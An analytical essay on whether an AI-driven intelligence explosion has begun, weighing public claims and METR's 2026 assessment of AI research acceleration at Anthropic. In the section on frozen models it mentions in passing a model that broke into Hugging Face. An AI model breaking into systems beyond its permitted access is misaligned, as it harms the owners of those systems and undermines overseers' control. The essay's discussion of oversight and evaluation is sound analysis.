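Even if the highest figure is right, it does not establish a runaway. If AI triples effective research effort and the gain then stays at three, progress in the economists' equation, with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, first becomes about 3.7 times as fast, then slows to its old rate after fewer than two doublings of capability. A runaway would require the gain to keep rising. Altman gives only one figure for one date, and calling the process "larval" assumes the further growth that has yet to be shown.

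Altman's bigger numbers are conditional. He writes that if AI allowed people to do a decade of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". That is true, but those speeds would be hard to reach. Even if machines did their share of the work instantly, they would have to do the tasks that now fill two-thirds of working time to triple the speed of research. Fitting a decade into a year would require 90%, and fitting it into a month would require more than 99%.

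Altman also describes loops outside the laboratory. AI earns money, which pays for more data centres, which run more AI. This resembles Land's loop between markets and machines, and it can work without any machine designing a better one. His other example is a population of humanoid robots that could run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and so build more robots. If people made the first million and each robot then built one copy a year, there would be about a billion after ten years. An economy that grew like that would easily pass the growth test, but it would not pass the feedback test unless later robots built faster, because every doubling would take a year.

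By its own account, the essay passes none of the four tests as of June 2025.

- *Upheaval.* Altman says that robots are not yet walking the streets, that people still die of disease and that most of us don't talk to AI all day. He even expects the 2030s to be much like today "in the most important ways".
- *Growth.* He predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating but gives no growth figures.
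- *Capability.* Humanity is "close to" building superintelligence, so it has not built it. He does say that ChatGPT is in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but his reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it. Electricity is powerful in that sense too.
- *Feedback.* This is where he comes closest, but he describes only a loop that still runs through human researchers.

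His opening line also sits badly with his "one smooth curve", which has no point where a takeoff could start.

### The definitions that Marcus tries

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies to all three men and complains that, as far as he knows, none of them has defined the term. This is fair to Altman but slightly unfair to Musk and Hassabis, who have given definitions, though not very useful ones. Marcus then tries several definitions himself.

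| Definition | Why Marcus thinks the world has not met it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Technology accelerates beyond human control | People can still switch it off | Feedback |
| Humans merge with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil predicted | They clearly have not | Upheaval |
| Nobody can see into the future any more | He thinks people still can | Upheaval |
| An age of abundance arrives | It has not, and companies are rehiring people | Growth |
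| A machine surpasses people at everything, as Good required | By his count AI can do at most two of ten sample tasks | Capability |

The ten tasks are his best evidence, because he had set them out about eighteen months earlier for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. But he did the count himself, and he did it before companies announced their mathematical results in the autumn of 2026.

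He is less convincing when he says that greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off. Butler had made a similar point in *Erewhon*, where people could give up their machines but only by doing themselves terrible harm. According to Al Jazeera, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to "have the option" to slow or pause AI development, which suggests that no such option yet existed in practice. Companies in a race may all be unable to stop, but that is a failure of coordination between people, which an arms race without any AI could also produce.

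Marcus also points to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This is evidence against an economic transformation. It is only weak evidence about self-improvement inside AI companies because, as Axios notes, even a rapid intelligence explosion there could take far longer to change daily life.

Several critics preferred Hassabis's wording, which they can accept because it commits him to so little. Marcus called "foothills" safer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera, "We aren't there yet," but agreed more with Hassabis, citing breakthroughs in mathematics and new cybersecurity threats.

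### Frozen models and the missing ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that current AI neither exceeds human intelligence nor repeatedly improves itself, the two requirements for a singularity that they take from Vinge.

They argue that today's language models cannot learn while running. Training sets a model's billions of internal numbers, called "weights", and using the model afterwards does not change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights before and after the break-in. To make a model smarter, people have to start another training run with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

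The facts are right, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine to change while it runs. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine, and it could do so without altering itself, just as engineers can build a computer without rewiring their own brains. Riemer and Peter make a stronger argument when they say that people start every training run. But the feedback test depends on how much of the time the human part takes, which they don't estimate.

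Their other objection is that "there is no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. AI drafts contracts better than most people but fails at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who claims AI is, say, twice as intelligent as humans. It works less well against Good, because his definition doesn't require a single scale. A machine that beat the best person at every intellectual task would surpass people however the tasks were weighted. Current AI falls short of that, as its failures at children's tasks show.

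Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed talk of the Singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September he also attributed the alarm about AI and cybersecurity to companies about to launch security products, saying there is no better way to create demand than to create a problem. He may be right about some of them. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so he had his own reasons to want calm customers, and neither side's motives can settle whether the claim is true. Huang has also made large claims himself. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports his claim that AGI has arrived. It is consistent to say that AGI has arrived and the Singularity hasn't only if the Singularity means more than capability.

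### Crossing a threshold without noticing

Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, took a middle position in remarks to Business Insider quoted by The Week. He sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep what it learns on the job. He compares it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is the frozen-weights point again, and it matters for research because human researchers get better over years of failed experiments. If an AI researcher can't, much of what it learns has to wait for the next training run, which slows each round of improvement but doesn't rule out a runaway.

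Bostrom also said that people might not notice the crossing, just as someone falling into a black hole passes its event horizon, the point of no return, without noticing any change around them.

Altman and Musk had used the event horizon to mean a point of no return, while Kurzweil had used it to mean a limit on what people can foresee. The two meanings are hard to reconcile in Altman's essay. If nobody can see past the horizon and we have crossed it, he should not have been able to say what 2026 would bring. His forecast of novel insights that year looks fairly good, which counts against a horizon in Kurzweil's sense. Altman also treats the horizon and the singularity as the same thing. In physics, the horizon lies some distance outside the singularity, which Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes as the point where the equations break down.

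In physics, a claim that someone has crossed a threshold can be testable even if the crossing is unnoticeable. The horizon of a black hole with the mass of the Sun is about 3 kilometres from the centre, and the distance grows in proportion to the mass. Because a theory specifies where the horizon is, an astronaut who knew the mass and her own distance from the centre could work out that she had crossed it, even if she felt nothing.

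For AI, the nearest thing to such a theory is the condition that returns to research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A laboratory could meet that condition without anyone feeling a change, so Bostrom's point is plausible, and believers can use it to answer the objection that life still seems normal. But it isn't evidence that the Singularity has begun, because life would also seem normal if no laboratory had met the condition.

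Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the Singularity has begun. If its start would be impossible to notice, an ordinary-looking world leaves the estimate at 20%. If its start would have a 50% chance of being obvious, an ordinary-looking world lowers the estimate to about 11%. Comparing the Singularity to an event horizon can therefore explain why normal life might not be evidence against the claim, but it can't raise the estimate.

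Altman's version is harder to test than Bostrom's. He expects amazing advances, but he also expects people to stop being amazed by them. Quiroz-Gutierrez says each new capability could then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Nothing can count against Altman's claim unless he says what he would expect to see if the Singularity had *not* begun.

### Bauschard and the mathematics of November 2026

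*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) points to particular events. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, published the essay on 28 November, after a week of remarkable announcements. He argues that AI is now producing new knowledge, that some of this knowledge helps to build better AI, and that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". He acknowledges that several of the claims still lack an independent check, but says his argument doesn't need all of them to hold.

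| Result | Status in Bauschard's account |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, a question open since 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed | An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just released a claimed proof |
| VP versus VNP, a 47-year-old question about which algebraic problems computers can solve efficiently | Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival claimed proofs five hours apart |
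| Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI claimed a solution in September |
| Faster matrix multiplication in theory | Independent mathematicians wrote up OpenAI's argument and extended it |
| Six papers from Google's Cogentic system, including one on factoring whole numbers | No outside expert had checked any of them |
| Two long-standing RSA challenge numbers factored | Done in September, with AI agents running known methods on a large scale |
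| A theory of quantum gravity | A physicist's proposal, after months of work with GPT-6 Astra |

The RSA results are the easiest to trust, because anyone can check them by multiplying the factors. They are also the least original, since Claude adapted decades-old software to run on up to 2,048 graphics chips. Bauschard calls the larger of the two RSA results "engineering muscle". The matrix result best combines novelty and verification. The most famous results were the newest, and Bauschard presents them as claims.

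If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, it is strong evidence of AI's capability. Yudkowsky noted that for decades people had named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, and a test chosen beforehand is better evidence than one chosen to fit the result. The proof would also make it hard to maintain that AI only remixes what people already know. But a human mathematician took part, and Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, not just mathematics. Mathematics is a much better sign of general ability than chess was, but a proof is either valid or not, which makes success easier to recognize and to train for than in most kinds of work.

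The new knowledge creates feedback only if it also helps AI improve faster. A proof about prime numbers doesn't shorten a training run, but the matrix result looks more promising because AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns grows roughly as n raised to some power. The power is 3 for the usual method. Mathematicians had proved that it could be as low as about 2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowers this to 2.25.

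The result is impressive mathematics, but it may never speed up computing in practice, because these powers leave out a constant factor that can be huge. Suppose the new method takes a billion times n^2.25 steps, while the ordinary method takes n³. The new method is faster only when n exceeds a trillion, whereas AI models typically use grids with thousands or tens of thousands of rows. The billion is a made-up figure, but large constants are why nobody trains models with the methods behind the old record either. Bauschard makes the same point about Google's factoring paper, whose method has too large a constant to threaten encryption.

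Bauschard says "the real headline" is that only three months separated a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis from a claimed full proof. That suggests fast progress, but it is a single interval, and he picked it because its endpoint was famous. It also measures progress in mathematics, where a company can get more results by using more computing power. Testing for feedback would require timing successive improvements in the AI itself.

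Google's leaders came closer to that kind of claim in October. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Sergey Brin, one of Google's two founders, described the company as just stepping onto an "RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. Unlike Altman's claim, Pichai's can be tested, by comparing Google's pace in October 2027 with its pace when he spoke. Doublings of capability would be better evidence than release dates.

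## 2026, measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Pichai's prediction about Google can't be tested until October 2027, but METR has already assessed whether progress has sped up at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the METR staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

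### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it.

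METR wrote roughly a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

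Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. It helps a little that in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's researchers also don't seem to have been looking for a large acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they had not expected one. METR explains that it would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on adding computing power, so a much faster pace would probably need some other input to grow remarkably.

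### From benchmark scores to a rate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model that best fit the models' results. As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points is an exponential improvement in the odds of success.

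METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumes about the distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Suppose a new model solves 60 out of 100 tasks and the last one solved 40. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the new model has improved by a fifth of the difficulty scale. If most of them are bunched in the middle, a small improvement is enough to solve the extra 20, because they are all nearly equally difficult.

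When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR thinks the plausible range is wider than its interval, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Two other problems could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on these may not carry over to choosing a research question or judging a messy result. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to its normal pace look like acceleration. If the earlier rate was a quarter below the company's long-run pace, for example, a rate measured at 1.9 times the earlier one would be only about 1.4 times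 the long-run pace.

The 1.9 figure may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and notes that the index has sometimes understated how much the models' real-world effects were growing.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. Epoch AI had found faster progress before METR began its work. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers can produce a jump like that by inventing a new method.

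METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

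The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of it. Without AI, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

Most of this help comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR heard of some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's account of the findings, AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

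### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months before for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

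METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In spring 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is little guide to 2026, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) published a larger survey of AI use, in which 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

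Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. For this reason, the company says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase would mean for research. In every model he tried, coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's caveat puts in doubt. He also notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

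Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would not measure the pace of progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. The table uses the economists' equation from the debate about the threshold to give a rough idea of the difference. It keeps λ, the return to effort, at 1.2 and shows how much faster progress would be at first if only researchers' productivity changed.

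| Researchers' productivity | Pace if compute counts for two-thirds of research effort | Pace if compute counts for one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |

METR's figures imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is compatible with a fourfold gain in productivity if compute matters a lot, or a twofold gain if it matters less. In April, Anthropic had claimed about a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this claim, taking it to mean that AI was worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour. METR's result makes the claim somewhat more plausible, but a twelvefold gain fits only if compute matters even more than in the middle column.

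### How the estimates moved during 2026

The first sign of a change came in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Until then, the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, describes this as six months of progress in 2.2 months.

A single model above the line could reflect a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in speed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers two less exciting explanations, that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an unusual amount of compute or that it tunes its models to its internal benchmarks. The tuning explanation is the opposite of what METR suggested when it compared Anthropic with other developers. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview but was less capable, was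 only one point above the old line. From public models alone, one could reasonably conclude that the level had risen once without a change in the rate of progress.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had also become less sure of this estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning the models were scoring too high for the tests to measure further gains.

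In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi mentions the figure in a list of complaints that a critic, Nathan Calvin, put to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Two readings six months apart can't support a date that precise. The share would reach about 51% in February 2027 if it kept gaining 25 percentage points every six months, but more than 90% if it followed an S-shaped curve, in which the odds grow by the same factor every six months. The index also measures how the work is divided, not how fast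 it goes. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the research as a whole would go only a third faster.

The estimates of the pace itself rose in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Less than 2 times, compared with working without AI | Anthropic, in its risk report |
| 22 September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in the system card for Opus 5.5 |
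| After September's card | 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 5 November | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR |

The last three rows are successive estimates of roughly the same thing, so the differences between them don't show a speedup in progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training these three models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

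The newer models make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, since several of them now fit the steeper line. They may even be slight evidence that the rate is rising. If the 1.7 described the first ten months after October 2025 and the 1.9 described all twelve, the rate in the last two months would have been about 2.9 times the old one. But one strong model at the end of the series could produce this result, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval.

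### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading the policy and METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed this threshold already. Her colleagues had reached a weaker conclusion about Anthropic's models of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

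Anthropic seems to have been less certain than its August report suggested. Brinsa quotes a private version in which the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2". METR calculated from one of the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated what was happening.

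The disagreement may be partly about what to count. METR measures a doubling of Anthropic's total pace against its past pace, while the August statement compares the pace with what it would be without AI. METR's central figures are about 2 for the first comparison and about 1.7 for the second, so a company could pass a threshold of two on one definition and miss it on the other. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

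The threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if research is much faster than it used to be. A runaway would require research to keep getting faster, so Anthropic's decision about its threshold won't settle whether one is underway.

### What a runaway would look like

A steady doubling of pace is not a runaway, however impressive it is, because progress is still exponential, only with a shorter doubling time.

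METR's main result compares one year with the years before it, so it is consistent with both a lasting doubling in the pace of progress and runaway acceleration. In all three hypothetical histories below, Anthropic makes two years of progress at the old pace in the first twelve months, as METR found. The figures are the number of months each successive gain takes, where a gain is the amount of progress that used to take twelve months.

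| History | 1st gain | 2nd gain | 3rd gain | 4th gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Burst that fades | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Runaway | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

If the first two gains ended in October 2026, the histories would be easy to tell apart by April 2027. By then, Anthropic would have made about two more gains in the runaway, one in the lasting doubling, and two-thirds of one in the burst. Telling them apart with real data would take longer, because the scores are noisy and new models arrive at irregular intervals.

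Shorter intervals would not be enough on their own, because a company that doubled its staff and chips every few months might also produce them through spending alone. Evaluators would need to track chips and headcount alongside the scores, and estimate how long people and experiments delay each round. They would also need harder tasks, since a benchmark can't show an acceleration once models have nearly mastered it. METR had some of this information in October, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

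A series of this kind should become easier to collect. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have offices, equipment and access to internal systems at Anthropic under a separate arrangement announced on 15 October. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact certain details of how its models are built.

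### Whether a loop has begun

People who think the loop has begun now have more evidence than Altman's remark that scientists feel more productive. Anthropic's progress sped up, faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and an outside team that hadn't expected to find a large effect attributes most of the speedup to AI. Anthropic also uses its newest models internally before releasing them, so each one can help build its successor. The circuit-design programs of the 1960s are weaker evidence of a loop, since they may only have kept progress from slowing down. If ideas are getting harder to find, even holding progress steady at double its old pace requires research effort to grow twice as fast as before, and AI seems to be supplying much of that growth.

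METR also saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within twelve months, and it sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and says it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic's redactions include the analysis behind that conclusion.

Those who think the threshold has not been crossed can point out that METR measured only one increase in pace, which automation can produce before it runs into a bottleneck. METR describes AI mainly as an assistant, and people still make the most important contributions to training. Even thezvi, who finds the report alarming, puts full recursive self-improvement in the future, perhaps less than a year away. If the true acceleration is near 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, there is little speedup to explain.

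METR's central figures also give a rough idea of how far the process has to go. A speedup of 1.7 would result if machines did 40% of the old work instantly while people and experiments took as long as before on the other 60%. Because that 60% would then take up nearly all the time in each round, doubling the speed again would require machines to take over half of it, including some of the work that METR found they could not yet do alone.
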